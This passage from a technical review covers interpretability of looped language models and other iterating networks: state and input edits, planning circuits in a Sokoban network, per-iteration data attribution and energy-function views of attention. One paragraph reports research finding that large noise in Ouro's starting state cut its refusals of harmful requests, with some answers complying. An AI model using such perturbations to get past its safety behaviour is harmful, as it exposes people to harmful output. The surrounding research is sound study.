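Suppose a run of the tanh map at input 0.3 has settled at 0.978, and someone sets the state to 0.5. The next values are 0.86, 0.97 and 0.98, so three iterations erase the edit. An edit that crosses the unstable point near −0.31, such as setting the state to −0.5, moves the run into the other basin, so it settles on a different answer.

Near a stable fixed point, a small edit made once shrinks like any other deviation, while an edit repeated after every iteration accumulates as the injected input does. Along a direction with eigenvalue 0.5, a single edit shrinks to 6% of its original size after four more iterations, while a repeated edit builds up to twice the size of a single one.

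A network without a fixed point can also undo an edit. Most edits change the state along one direction, so the next iteration may reach the same conclusion again from the rest of the state. For example, if a prompt asks about the country shaped like a boot, deleting "Italy" from the state leaves the information about the shape, and the network may use it to infer "Italy" again.

### Swapping and deleting concepts

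Wang and Reid tested this in Ouro-2.6B, Huginn and the ordinary transformer Qwen3.6-27B. Their edits use the Jacobian lens. For a word whose row in the output layer is u, the direction at layer v is

d = Jᵥᵀu / ‖Jᵥᵀu‖,

where Jᵥ is the lens's average Jacobian. Moving the state along d raises the word's score at the lens's target faster than any other move of the same size. Deleting the concept means replacing the state h with h − (h · d)d. A swap moves the state's component from one concept's direction to another's. Both edits apply at every token.

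The swap test used questions whose answers depended on an intermediate concept. A trial succeeded if replacing that concept changed the answer to the one implied by the new concept. Replacing Italy with France, for example, should turn a question about the lira into one about the franc. The deletion test used questions that a model had answered correctly. The researchers deleted the concept each question was about and counted the answers that stayed correct. They then repeated the test by deleting, at each layer and token, the ten word directions that best reconstruct the state.

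| Where the edit applies | Swaps that changed the answer (of 192) | Correct after deleting one direction | Correct after deleting ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, middle layers | 80 | 26 of 36 | 23 of 36 |
| Ouro, iterations 2 to 4 | 73 | 30 of 42 | 0 of 42 |
| Ouro, iteration 2 only | 40 | 42 of 42 | 6 of 42 |
| Ouro, iteration 4 only | 48 | 32 of 42 | 0 of 42 |
| Huginn, last three lens windows | 25 | 17 of 28 | 1 of 28 |
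| Huginn, second-to-last window only | 5 | 28 of 28 | 27 of 28 |
| Huginn, last window only | 25 | 17 of 28 | 0 of 28 |

Swaps in Ouro worked about as often as in Qwen if they lasted through all the remaining iterations, and much less often if they covered only one iteration. Wang and Reid tracked the rank of both answers to see why. When a swap in iteration 2 failed, the later iterations had undone it. The new answer had typically reached rank 7 by the end of iteration 2, but it fell to rank 44 by the end of the run while the original returned to first place. When a swap in iteration 4 failed, it had come too late to displace the original answer, which was already in first place, and the new answer rose only to rank 11.

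Wang and Reid conclude that edits to Ouro must span every remaining iteration, but their counts support this only for some kinds of content. Swapping countries in iteration 2 alone changed 31 of 48 answers, and sustaining the swap to the end changed 33. Sustaining it helped more for months, where the number of changed answers rose from 0 to 16, and for animals, where it rose from 9 to 24. Deletion worked almost as well in iteration 4 alone as in all three iterations, so a deletion in Ouro has to include the last iteration but may not need the earlier ones.

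Some models without loops also need an edit to be sustained. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) reports that replacing the activation at one block of a Qwen or Llama model had almost no effect, while replacing it at all later layers produced the target answer on every prompt.

In Huginn, edits worked only in the last lens window, which is about two iterations long. Edits made in the previous window had almost no effect on the answer.

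Deleting one direction from the state at Ouro's second iteration left all 42 answers correct, but deleting the ten directions that best reconstruct the state left only 6 correct. Someone who had tried deleting only one direction would have concluded that the answers depended on nothing in iteration 2. Deleting ten directions belonging to random words left 37 answers correct, so the damage doesn't come simply from losing ten dimensions. However, the random directions probably hold much less of the state, so some of the damage could come from removing more of it.

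Making an edit stronger does not compensate for its failure to last. Doubling the strength of the swaps cut the number of successes from 73 to 14 in Ouro and from 25 to 2 in Huginn.

### Weakening and swapping Huginn's input

Wang and Reid asked whether Huginn stores an answer in its state once the answer becomes readable, or keeps recomputing it. They changed only the injected input, not the state.

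First they multiplied the input by a constant from a chosen iteration onwards, on eight prompts. With a constant of 0.75, seven or eight of the prompts still produced the original next word. With 0.25 or less, none did, even when the change covered only the last four of the sixteen iterations. When they removed the input completely from iteration 8 onwards, the answer's median rank was 11 through iteration 7, then 2,749, then about 40,000, which is no better than chance.

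An answer stored in the state should have survived, since the state was not directly changed. But Huginn never received such a faint input in training, so the update map may have malfunctioned. The other test avoids this problem by replacing the injected input with that of another prompt of the same length. It used three pairs of prompts that differed in one word, swapped them in both directions, and began the swap at different iterations. In all 30 configurations the model gave the new prompt's answer, including when the swap began at iteration 12. The old answer faded within about two iterations, and the new one ranked near the top within about four.

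Together, the tests indicate that Huginn recomputes the answer from the input at every iteration and retains only about two iterations' worth of its earlier state. A strongly attracting fixed point behaves the same way. The swap alone would also fit a memory that new content overwrites, but such a memory would have kept its answer when the input disappeared, because nothing replaced it. Recomputation also explains why edits in Huginn's second-to-last window had so little effect, as the model still had several iterations to recompute what they changed. The evidence comes from few prompts, though, and a problem with many dependent steps might force the state to carry partial results.

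Olszowiec and colleagues found a similar recovery when they added random noise to the starting state of the last prompt token. Huginn, Parcae and a retrofitted OLMo, which all use injection, produced broken text and refused requests as often as usual, even when the noise was 50 times as large as the state. Ouro, which does not use injection, produced broken or unrelated text when the noise was four times as large. With noise twice as large as the state, Ouro-1.4B refused 25% of safety requests instead of 73%, although only 12 of the 73 answers that changed complied with the harmful request. The comparison is uneven because the models with injection normally start from random noise, while Ouro starts from the prompt itself.

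### Putting an inserted concept into words

Wang and Reid also tested whether a model can name a concept that they put into its state. In the verbal-report test, just before the model named a concept it had already computed, they swapped that concept for another. The new word reached the top five in 124 of 126 cases (98%) in Huginn, 106 of 133 (80%) in Ouro and 69% in Qwen.

In the introspection test, a concept that the model was not computing was inserted, and the model was asked to name what it was thinking of. In Huginn, none of 97 concepts reached the top 100 at any strength, although the strongest insertions improved the median rank from 40,666 to 16,258. Ouro ranked the inserted concept first in 31% of cases. Qwen's best result was rank 173. Increasing the strength moved "lightning" from rank 7,524 to 8 in Ouro and from 15,969 to 3,151 in Huginn.

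Wang and Reid attribute Ouro's success to its training, which applied the output layer after every iteration. But the two tests also differ in where the edit applies. The swap covers every token, including the one where the answer appears, so in Huginn it may only change a word that is about to be output. The insertion covers only the user's instruction, so attention has to carry the concept to the answer. The inserted concept is also missing from Huginn's injected input, so recomputing from that input would tend to remove it. Inserting the concept into the injected input as well would help distinguish these explanations.

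### Edits that last, and patches from the wrong moment

An edit can persist despite input injection. In Liang and colleagues' two small models, one with injection and one without, replacing an entity redirects the rest of the chain because each step starts from the previous result instead of deriving it again. The models also rarely recover from mistakes. In the model without injection, advancing one state by a single iteration damaged later entities even after the intervention ended.

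A patch with the right content can still fail if it comes from the wrong iteration. In the model without injection, patching in a newly computed entity gave the next step a score of 0.650. After further iterations, a lens still identified the entity 96.9% of the time, but the score had dropped to 0.038. Adding a single direction, shared across positions, raised it to 0.698. In the other model, a similar direction marks whether a relation in the chain has yet to be used. Replacing an unused relation's state with its later, used state cut accuracy on that step to 9.4%. Adding the direction restored it to 93.8%, whereas a random direction of the same size had no effect.

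Kohli and colleagues patched the state of a four-layer block that answered two-step questions by running twice. They corrupted the first half of the question, restored the original state at one layer, and measured how much the answer recovered. Restoring the state at any layer of the first iteration helped, because the second iteration could use the same weights to look up the second fact.

They also used patching to expose a shortcut. An earlier version of their task had produced models that seemed to follow chains of 80 relations after training on at most 40. On one 60-step question, they replaced the state at every token, layer and iteration in turn with one from another question. The large effects came mostly near the end of the chain, so the model was inferring the answer from the last few relations. Their model receives the input only once, and the patches included the initial embeddings,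 so later iterations could not reread a replaced relation from the input. The lack of effect from patching earlier relations is therefore good evidence that the model did not use them.

In *Cross-Loop Query Handoff*, Mu and Wang (2026) copied parts of Ouro's attention between iterations. Attention compares a token's query with the keys of earlier tokens and reads the values of those that match. Each test prompt listed who has which box and what each box contains, and ended with a question like "What color is in Bob's box?" Mu and Wang selected questions that Ouro got wrong after iteration 1 and right after iteration 3. At every layer, they copied the last token's queries from iteration 3 into iteration 1, then read the answer at the end of iteration 1 so that later iterations couldn't affect it.

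This corrected 90% of the errors in Ouro-1.4B and 97% in Ouro-2.6B. Queries from another question corrected 24% and 21%, about the 25% expected by chance. In a separate set of questions, late keys and values from the relevant facts corrected only 26% and 33%. The effect was much weaker on questions about real passages. In Ouro-2.6B it corrected 34% of the errors, compared with 19% for another question's queries, and in Ouro-1.4B there was almost no difference between the two.

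They also froze parts of attention at their first values during iterations 2 to 4. Freezing the last token's queries removed the whole benefit of the later iterations, while freezing similar parts elsewhere left it intact. In Ouro-2.6B, freezing the values of the relevant facts pushed accuracy below its level after iteration 1. Freezing the keys as well restored 41% of the benefit, so much of the damage evidently came from combining early values with late keys, which never happens in a normal run.

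Wu and colleagues froze a small looped network that follows links through a graph and trained a linear map to adjust every token's state before one additional iteration. With one map, that iteration advanced one link in 99.6% of cases, compared with 48.2% without the map. Another map made it advance two links in 98.2% of cases. The one-link map became less reliable with repeated use, and by the third successive application it was right only 56.3% of the time. In a lightly fine-tuned Ouro-2.6B, a map applied before iterations 2, 3 and 4 raised the number of correct answers to eight-step questions from 0 to 251 of 256. Copying only the attention patterns of 16 attention components in the fourth iteration gave 248 correct answers, while patterns from the wrong iteration gave none.

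### A protocol for interventions

*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* reports that steering a version of Ouro along directions that predict a correct answer did not improve its answers. The directions may predict correct answers without causing them, or later iterations may have undone the steering.

1. Fix the random starting state, if the model has one, and replace a state with an exact copy of itself. The output should not change at all.
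2. Find the iterations in which the content is readable, and edit it there with a direction fitted for that part of the run. Take patches from a matching stage of the computation, and try several neighbouring iterations in case the content is readable but no longer usable.
3. Compare an edit in one iteration with the same edit in every remaining iteration and in the last one only. If the early edit fails and the sustained one works, later iterations are probably rebuilding the content.
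4. Read the state after each iteration that follows the edit. New content that appears and then fades points to recomputation, while content that never gets near the top points to an edit that was too weak or too late.
5. If the old content returns, change what the network rebuilds it from. In a model with injection, that means swapping the injected input for that of a matched prompt, which keeps the input within the range the model knows.
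6. Repeat the edit with several directions. Compare it with a random edit of the same size, a patch from an unrelated question, and the same edit at a token that should not matter.

When removing content from the state leaves the answer unchanged, this is good evidence that the network does not use the content only if the content stayed out of the state until the end of the run and the same method changes answers in other cases. Comparing edits of different durations takes little compute in looped models with two to four iterations, because there are few combinations to try. In a model that runs for 16 or more iterations, measuring how quickly a small edit fades would show which combinations are worth testing.

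## Tracing features and circuits when every iteration shares its weights

An edit to the state affects a single run, whereas a circuit should describe every run. Researchers usually write a circuit as a list of components, such as attention head 3 in layer 10 or neuron 512 in layer 20. In a looped model, a component's layer and number don't specify the iteration.

The head may not do the same job in every iteration. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) found a clear case of this in a small network that plays the puzzle game Sokoban and runs its layers three times before each move. One of its channels marks the player's square in the first iteration but signals in the last that the next move is to the left. Someone who recorded only one of these iterations would mislabel the channel for the other.

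### Editing weights that every iteration uses

Editing weights is harder than editing states, because an edited weight affects every iteration. In the appendix to their study of looped transformers, Zhang and colleagues chose a band of iterations and used gradients to find the weights that mattered most in that band. They looked at rows of weights in the MLP, the part of a layer that works on each token separately, and perturbed the rows they found. The damage grew with every iteration and was no greater inside the chosen band than outside it.

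Peter Hase and colleagues showed in 2023 that locating a computation in an ordinary transformer doesn't predict which weights to edit. Zhang and colleagues argue that in a looped model this follows from the architecture, since changing a weight affects every iteration.

That argument is a little too strong, because a changed weight is present in every iteration but has an effect only when its neuron is active. Suppose a neuron's activation over four iterations is 0, 0, 2, 0, and an edit raises its output weight by 0.1. The neuron's output changes by 0.2 in the third iteration and not at all in the others. The lack of specificity is therefore a finding about these particular networks, and a network with neurons that fire only at certain times might allow targeted edits. Errors also carry over from one iteration to the next, so some growth in damage would appear whichever iteration the edit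 acted in.

Patching avoids the problem because researchers can replace a component's output in one iteration and leave the rest alone. Zhang and colleagues used patching to trace most of the effect between positions to the first layer's attention. Its effect was about ten times as large as that of the second layer's attention, with the two MLPs in between. One attention layer is therefore mainly responsible for moving results along the sequence in each iteration. To locate a computation in such a network, it helps to specify both the component and the iteration.

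### Feature dictionaries across iterations

A looped model produces new states for each layer in every iteration, so researchers training a sparse autoencoder on these states have to decide how to combine them.

The simplest choice is to train one dictionary on the states from all iterations. Each feature then has a single definition, and its strength can be compared across the run. However, the most common states dominate training. If a model runs for 32 iterations and converges by the eighth, about three quarters of the states are near copies of the final one, and features that appear only before convergence have little influence on the dictionary. Sampling fewer late states would reduce this imbalance, but it wouldn't help with directions whose meaning changes during the run, like the Sokoban channel.

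Training a separate dictionary for each iteration keeps such meanings apart, but a feature in one dictionary has no fixed counterpart in the others. A researcher therefore has to match features across dictionaries before tracing anything from one iteration to the next. Iterations beyond those in the training data also have no dictionary, which matters for models that can run longer than usual.

A compromise is to train one dictionary that also receives the iteration number as input. All iterations share its features, but what activates a feature can change from one iteration to the next.

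The choice between a shared dictionary and separate ones makes no difference after convergence, because every dictionary then keeps giving the same readings. It matters most before convergence, and for the large looped models that stop after two to four iterations. Separate dictionaries would at least be practical for those models.

Nobody seems to have published any of these for a looped transformer. Zhang and colleagues noted in July 2026 that researchers had not yet extended feature-level circuit tracing to such models. None of the work on deep equilibrium models described in earlier sections uses a feature dictionary either. *WriteSAE* (2026) deals with sparse autoencoders for recurrent state, but most recurrent networks take in a new word at every step, so their state differs from one that settles on a fixed input.

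### Circuit tracing in an image generator

The closest worked example comes from image-generating diffusion models. In *DifFRACT*, Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (2026) traced circuits in FLUX.1[schnell], a transformer that processes text and image tokens in two parallel streams. They ran it for four denoising steps.

They trained a transcoder to imitate each MLP, with one transcoder per layer and stream. Each one also receives the timestep t, which rescales and shifts the MLP's input x before the transcoder looks for features:

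x′ = x ⊙ (1 + s(t)) + b(t), z = ReLU(W x′ + c), output = D z + e.

Here ⊙ multiplies two lists component by component, s(t) and b(t) are learned functions of the timestep, z holds the feature activations, and W, D, c and e are learned weights. The timestep changes what activates a feature but not the feature's column in D, so an active feature always pushes the output in the same direction.

In principle a transcoder doesn't need the timestep, because the MLP never receives it and computes the same function at every step, as an MLP in a looped transformer does. But a transcoder has to imitate that function with few active features, and the typical inputs change from step to step. Without the timestep, the transcoders for the text stream had twice the error or needed several times as many active features. This is the best available evidence that a single plain dictionary would be a poor choice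 for a looped model, although a denoising step probably changes the input distribution differently than a loop does.

To build a circuit, Mazur and colleagues pick a target feature at one layer, position and denoising step. They freeze the attention patterns and the scaling part of normalisation at their values for that input. The target's value before the ReLU then equals a constant plus a sum of contributions from earlier features, from the input embeddings and from the transcoders' errors. An earlier feature contributes

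A = z (g ⊙ m)ᵀ d,

where z is its activation, d is its column in D, m is a scaling that the model applies to the MLP's output at that timestep, and g is the derivative of the target with respect to the state that the feature adds to. The result is an attribution graph, with features as nodes and contributions as links.

The graph for a target in the image stream typically has about 10,000 nodes, because the same feature counts as a separate node at every position. Merging positions leaves 900 to 1,000 nodes and at least 270,000 links. Pruning then removes more than half of the nodes and about nine tenths of the links, but raises the error by about four percentage points. Computing one graph can take up to 1,000 backward passes, or about 40 minutes on an H100 data-centre GPU.

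The graphs reproduced a known shift, in which the prompt drives the early denoising steps and the image drives the later ones. Mazur and colleagues also used the graphs to choose interventions, and annotators judged the results without knowing which images had been altered. In one experiment, the researchers tried to override the colour the model gives an object by default. Changing features chosen from the graph succeeded more often than changing the target feature alone, and destroyed the object less often than changing features that were merely active at the same time. The researchers had looked through roughly 2,000 features and 150 graphs to find their cases, so these results don't show how often an arbitrary graph leads to a correct explanation. However, they decided whether to keep each graph before they knew whether its intervention would work.

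The main obstacle to applying this method to looped models is that each graph covers only one denoising step. Much of the interesting computation in a looped model passes from one iteration to the next, so the graph would have to cover all of them. Ouro-1.4B has 96 virtual layers over its four iterations, compared with the 16 layers that Mazur and colleagues traced, so transcoder errors would enter at many more points.

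### A network that plans its moves in Sokoban

The fullest account of how an iterating network's weights produce its behaviour is of the Sokoban network. In Sokoban, the player must push boxes onto targets but cannot pull them, so one wrong push can make a puzzle unsolvable. The network uses an architecture that Arthur Guez and colleagues introduced in 2019. It has about 1.3 million parameters, and its core consists of three convolutional layers with 32 channels each. A channel is a grid with one number for each square of the board. All three layers run three times before each move and receive the encoded board each time.

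The network learned only from rewards, without a built-in model of the game. Its state carries over from one move to the next, and the board normally changes in between. Researchers can also give the network "thinking steps", during which the player stays still and the network sees the same board repeatedly. During these steps it updates its state on a constant input, like the other networks in this report.

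#### Probes for planned moves

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, trained probes to predict, for each square, the direction from which the player would next enter it and the direction in which the player would next push a box off it. Either answer could be "never". Each probe received only the 32 numbers that one layer holds for that square, yet it predicted far better than a probe given the raw board.

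The predictions formed connected routes from boxes to targets when drawn as arrows on the board. Several routes grew at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and they sometimes changed when they ran into an obstacle. The predictions became more accurate over the iterations when the network had five thinking steps (15 extra iterations).

To test whether the network used these plans, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route and a long one. They added the probe's direction for "never" to the squares of the short route, and a direction for the desired move to the start of the long route. The table shows how often the network then solved the level by the long route.

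| Where the edit applies | Player's route | Box's route | Player's route, random directions | Box's route, random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 1 | 94.6% | 56.2% | 33.7% | 31.5% |
| Layer 2 | 90.1% | 72.7% | 29.8% | 30.9% |
| Layer 3 | 98.8% | 80.6% | 27.8% | 4.1% |

In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) ran a similar test on ordinary hard levels, using another network of the same design. Their probe for box moves was right more than 90% of the time even 50 moves ahead. Editing the state with it changed the box's direction as intended in 49% of cases, or 82.5% if any of the three other directions counted as a success. The probe for the player's moves was also fairly accurate, with an F1 score (a measure that combines missed and false predictions) of 72%, but edits based on it worked in only 7% of cases, or 21%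 by the looser count.

The two groups' results for the player's route look contradictory, probably in part because they used different levels. In the handmade levels, only the player's own route was left open. Taufeeque and colleagues later found that the channels for player moves matter only when the player isn't pushing a box, and the tests on ordinary levels did not exclude pushes.

#### The channels that hold the plan

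In 2025, Taufeeque and colleagues showed that probes are unnecessary for this network. They inspected all 96 channels by hand and found 59 that hold parts of the plan. A high value in a "box right" channel at some square means a box on that square will go right. Some channels are short-term and cover roughly the next ten moves, while others cover later ones, so the network can store two different pushes for the same square. After the first push, the later one moves into the short-term channel.

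To check the labels, they erased what each group of channels had stored from the previous step and let the network recompute the values from the current board. Erasing the 59 plan channels lowered the share of solved levels by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37 channels. Erasing a random set of 37 plan channels still lowered it by 41.3%, so the number of channels does not explain the difference.

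Editing the channels directly also redirected the network more often than editing along probe directions did. It succeeded in 86.3% of cases for box moves, compared with 82.5% for the probes, and in 53.2% for player moves, compared with 20.7%. The researchers think the probes had also put weight on channels that merely correlate with the plan. Editing four other channels, which spread the chosen next move over the whole board, controlled the network in 99.7% of cases.

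#### The kernels that extend it

Because each channel has a clear meaning, the weights between channels can be interpreted. A kernel is a small grid of weights that computes a channel's new value at a square from the old values at and around it. For example, a corridor might have eight squares, with a box on square 1 and a target on square 8. Kernels that respond to the board switch on "box right" at square 1, where the box stands, and at square 7, from which a push would reach the target. One extension kernel copies the activation forwards one square at a time, to 2, 3 and so on, while another copies it backwards, to 6, 5 and so on. The plan is complete when the two chains of activations meet in the middle.

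Other kernels pass activation from one direction's channel to another's, which lets a route turn a corner. They are weaker than the straight ones, so the network plans a turn mainly when it can't go straight. Walls produce negative values, which the same extension kernels carry back along a blocked route. The negative values erase the route and let an alternative emerge. To confirm this, the researchers forced these negative values to be positive on 512 levels. The neighbouring part of the route then remained in 85% of cases in the long-term channels and 49% in the short-term ones, where negative values also have other uses.

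If two routes compete for one box, their short-term channels suppress each other at the shared square until only the stronger one remains. When the researchers removed the kernels between "down" and "right", both routes stayed active. This evidence from the weights corrects a low-confidence conclusion in Taufeeque and colleagues' 2024 paper that the network does not generate several plans and choose between them. They had concluded this partly because no probe could find a value for each plan.

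Timing mostly determines which route the network chooses. The researchers started the network from a state in which a route of 13 squares and a route of 7 each needed two more squares to reach the target. It chose the longer one, whose activation arrived more strongly. When the longer route needed three more squares and the shorter one two, it chose the shorter one. The network usually takes short routes because they connect first, and nothing in the plan channels represents a route's length. Training deducted 0.1 points for every move, so the learned preference differs from the reward that produced it, although the difference is harmless in this game.

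#### Extra thinking steps

Six thinking steps at the start raise the share of solved levels from 76.6% to 81.3% at medium difficulty and from 42.8% to 49.7% on hard levels. More iterations help because each convolution kernel moves the plan by only one square, so a long route takes time to connect. When the network ran without thinking steps on levels it solved only with them, it put the first box on a target about four moves too early, before it had a complete plan.

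The network also gains time to plan without added thinking steps. Early in a level, the player often walks in a circle without touching a box, even though every move is penalized. Taufeeque and colleagues (2024) found that the decoded plan was unusually poor when such a circle began and improved faster than usual while it lasted. Adding six thinking steps removed about three quarters of the early circles. When the researchers trained new networks with a smaller penalty for waiting than for moving, waiting replaced many of the circles.

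#### Changing the rule everywhere at once

Shared weights make it hard to change one step of a computation but easy to change every step at once. The network trained on 10 × 10 boards, and on much larger ones its plans fade before they connect. In 2025, Taufeeque and colleagues used a factor of 1.2 to scale up the kernels that maintain and extend the plan. The network could then solve a zigzag puzzle at sizes up to 25 × 25, up from 15 × 15, and another puzzle at 40 × 40. The paper's main text gives the factor for the 40 × 40 board as 1.4, but its appendix gives 1.2 and describes a plan that gets stuck in a loop at 1.4.

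Weight sharing also makes the explanation shorter, because the same few kernels account for the plan's growth in every iteration. Four other networks trained from different random weights developed the same kinds of channels and kernels.

Taufeeque and colleagues have no clear label for 21 channels and cannot explain how the network decides which box to move next. Shifting an obstacle or the player slightly can change the plan for no apparent reason.

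It is also doubtful how far the approach would carry over to language models. The Sokoban network's state is laid out like the board, and single channels have clear meanings. Taufeeque and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder on each layer in 2024, but every interpretable feature they found was already present in a single channel. For features that represent the next move, the autoencoders' F1 scores averaged 5.9% lower than those of the channels. In a looped language model, researchers would first have to find the right units, and the weights between them would be harder to interpret.

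### Which training examples shaped which iteration

Another way to explain a computation is to find the training examples that produced it. An existing method, TracIn, does this by comparing gradients. If a training example and a test example would change the weights in similar directions, training on the first probably lowered the loss on the second. In a looped model, TracIn gives one score for the whole run. *Step-resolved data attribution for looped transformers* (Kaissis, Mildenberger and colleagues, 2026) divides that score among the iterations.

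The division is possible because the gradient for a shared weight is already a sum. If hₜ is the state after iteration t, w the shared weights and ℓ the loss, then iteration t contributes

φₜ = (dℓ/dhₜ)(∂hₜ/∂w),

where the second factor holds the previous state fixed. Adding up φₜ over all iterations gives the full gradient. For a training example a and a test example b, the influence on iteration t is

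Iₜ(a, b) = Σₖ ηₖ ∇ℓ(wₖ; a) · φₜ(wₖ; b),

where k runs over saved checkpoints of the model and ηₖ is the learning rate at each. The values of Iₜ add up exactly to the TracIn score. An example with an influence of +3 on the second iteration and −3 on the sixth would have a total of zero, and TracIn alone would make it look irrelevant.

Storing a full gradient for every example and iteration would take too much memory, so Kaissis and colleagues compress the gradients while computing them. For a 135-million-parameter model that loops 32 times, compression reduces storage to about a thousandth, and the scores differ from the exact ones by about 4%.

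They first applied the method to a looped transformer that determines whether a string has an odd number of ones. On the alternating string 0101…, the influence rose and fell with a period of four iterations, and the hidden state at the answer position cycled through four clusters at the same pace. They then replaced the output layer with a table that assigns an answer to each cluster. The table gave the right answer on all the alternating strings they tried and on about 93% of other strings of length 40.

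If the network took in one bit per iteration, we would expect a period of four. On 0101…, the running count goes even, odd, odd, even and then repeats, so the current bit and the count together pass through four combinations. We cannot tell from the alternating string alone whether the period comes from the network having exactly four states or from the input. The 93% on other strings is therefore more informative.

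On Sudokus, influence lasted further into the run for harder test puzzles, which also gained most from additional iterations. Kaissis and colleagues also report that hard training puzzles exert their influence later in the run than easy ones, but the difference is tiny, though statistically significant. For the hardest test puzzles, 25.3% of the influence of hard training puzzles fell in the second half of the run, compared with 24.3% for easy training puzzles.

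Kaissis and colleagues turned a chat model with 328 million parameters into a looped model and trained it with four iterations on average. On GSM8K, influence grew almost exponentially towards the end of the run, and the last iteration usually received at least half of the total. This happened whether the model ran for 2 iterations or 16. The researchers suggest that the hidden state contains a step counter, since the model seems to distinguish the last iterations from earlier ones.

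Convergence would produce the same pattern without a counter. Near a fixed point, a change made with n iterations to go is multiplied by Jⁿ before it reaches the output, as in the series for attribution by implicit differentiation. If each iteration halves a change, the last iteration has 53% of the total influence in a run of four iterations and 50% in a run of 16, and each earlier iteration has half as much influence as the one after it. The model's accuracy on GSM8K also stopped improving after four iterations, which is consistent with a state that has nearly settled. Measuring how quickly small changes shrink in this model would show whether convergence alone explains the pattern.

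Like other methods that compare gradients, these scores do not establish that removing a training example would change the model's behaviour. They also depend on how many iterations the gradients cover. If training computes gradients through only the last few iterations, using the same shortcut in the analysis makes the influence score for every earlier iteration exactly zero, whatever those iterations do. Kaissis and colleagues avoided this in the chat model by computing gradients through the whole run, which requires a lot of computing resources when there are many iterations.

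## What an energy function shows about an answer

An energy function gives each state of a network a single number, whereas an attribution graph for one output can have thousands of nodes. Networks that settle by lowering an energy therefore seem easy to follow, since anyone can watch the energy fall during a run and compare the energies of two answers. How much this explains depends on how the energy is computed. People can work it out by hand for the oldest such networks, but in recent ones another neural network computes it.

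### A Hopfield network with two memories

The units of John Hopfield's 1982 network each take the value 1 or −1. The weight wᵢⱼ between units i and j is the same in both directions, and the energy is

E = −½ Σ wᵢⱼ sᵢ sⱼ,

where sᵢ is the value of unit i and the sum runs over all i and j that differ. To store a set of patterns, one multiplies the values of units i and j in each pattern, adds up the products and divides by the number of units. The result is wᵢⱼ. To retrieve a pattern, the network updates one unit at a time, giving it the sign of its weighted input Σⱼ wᵢⱼ sⱼ. Such an update never raises the energy.

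Suppose four units store the patterns (1, 1, 1, 1) and (1, 1, −1, −1). Units 1 and 2 agree in both patterns, and so do units 3 and 4. For every other pair the products cancel, which leaves

E = −½(s₁s₂ + s₃s₄).

The state (1, 1, 1, −1) has energy 0. If unit 3 updates first, it copies unit 4's −1, and the network reaches the second memory. If unit 4 updates first, it copies unit 3's 1, and the network reaches the first memory. Both memories have energy −1, the lowest possible value. If units 3 and 4 update at the same time, they swap values forever and the energy stays at 0.

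Of the 16 possible states, four have energy −1, eight have 0 and four have 1. Moving from one memory to the other by flipping one unit at a time requires passing through a state with energy 0, so a barrier of height 1 separates them. The two terms of the energy also show where the problem in the starting state is, since s₁s₂ is 1 and s₃s₄ is −1.

The energy doesn't show which memory is the right one, because both have energy −1. The order of the updates determines which one the network reaches. The negatives of the memories, (−1, −1, −1, −1) and (−1, −1, 1, 1), also have energy −1 and are just as stable, although nobody stored them. Such states are called spurious memories. These two can't be distinguished from the stored memories by the weights either, because storing the negatives instead would have produced the same weights.

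### Attention as one step of descent

A classical Hopfield network can store only about as many patterns as it has units, up to a constant factor. Hubert Ramsauer and colleagues removed this limit in *Hopfield Networks is All You Need* (2020) with a network whose state z is a list of continuous numbers. For stored patterns m₁, m₂, … its energy is, up to a constant,

E(z) = ½‖z‖² − (1/β) log Σᵢ exp(β mᵢ·z),

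where β sets how sharply the network distinguishes between patterns. A gradient step of size 1 replaces z with a weighted average of the patterns:

z ← Σᵢ pᵢ mᵢ, with pᵢ proportional to exp(β mᵢ·z).

Attention has the same form, with z as the query. One attention operation is exactly one step of this descent if the keys and values both equal the stored patterns and β is 1/√d, where d is the number of components in each key (Alswaidan and Varner, 2026, *Stochastic Attention via Langevin Dynamics on the Modern Hopfield Energy*).

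The tanh map z ← tanh(2z + 0.3) is a tiny network of this kind. It stores the patterns 1 and −1 with β = 2, and the input of 0.3 tilts the landscape towards 1. Its energy is

E(z) = ½z² − ½ log(e^(2z+0.3) + e^(−2z−0.3)).

In the run from z = 0, the energy falls from −0.37 to −0.48, −0.62 and −0.65, and ends at −0.66. The lower attractor has an energy of −0.37, and the unstable point between the two attractors has an energy of −0.32. The energy must therefore rise by 0.33 for a state to leave the upper attractor, but by only 0.05 for it to leave the lower one. A run from −0.5 still settles at the lower attractor, because descent can't raise the energy even by that small amount.

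Ramsauer and colleagues also used the energy to describe trained transformers. Each minimum of the energy averages over all the patterns, averages over some of them, or holds a single one. They report that attention components in the first layers mostly average over all the patterns, while those in higher layers mostly average over subsets. This describes how broadly a component gathers information, but not which information it selects.

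*Revisiting Transformer Layer Parameterization Through Causal Energy Minimization* (Xu, Couturier and colleagues, 2026) shows that attention is a gradient step on an energy function only if it uses the same weights for keys and values, and the same weights for queries and its output. The rest of the layer needs a similar restriction. Models built this way, with up to hundreds of millions of parameters, could match ordinary ones, but ordinary transformers learn these weights separately. *Attention as Intrinsic Optimizer* (Ren, Ouyang and colleagues, 2025) explicitly presents the energy as an interpretation of attention, and attributes some of real models' greater flexibility to their freely learned value weights.

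Xu and colleagues point out that a single step also rarely gets close to a minimum. The next layer of a transformer has different weights and therefore a different energy, so no single energy has to fall from the first layer to the last.

The Hopfield update moves one state among fixed patterns, while a transformer layer changes all the tokens at once. In *Hyperspherical Energy Transformer with Recurrent Depth*, Hu, Zou and Xu (2025) note that if every token descended the Hopfield energy towards the others, they would all end up in one place. Their looped model therefore uses an attention energy that pushes tokens apart and a second energy that aligns each token with a set of learned directions. They call the design interpretable because each component has a known function. The geometric functions are known, but someone would still have to find out what the learned directions represent.

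### Energy-Based Transformers adjust the prediction

The Energy-Based Transformers that Gladstone and colleagues published in July 2025 learn their energy from data. A transformer receives a text x and a candidate ŷ for the next word, in the form of a probability for every word in the vocabulary. It returns the energy E(x, ŷ). The update is

ŷ ← ŷ − α ∇E(x, ŷ) + noise,

where the gradient is with respect to ŷ and α is the step size. During training, the loss compares the final candidate with the correct word, and the gradient for the weights passes back through every step. At test time, the model can also produce several candidates and keep the one with the lowest energy.

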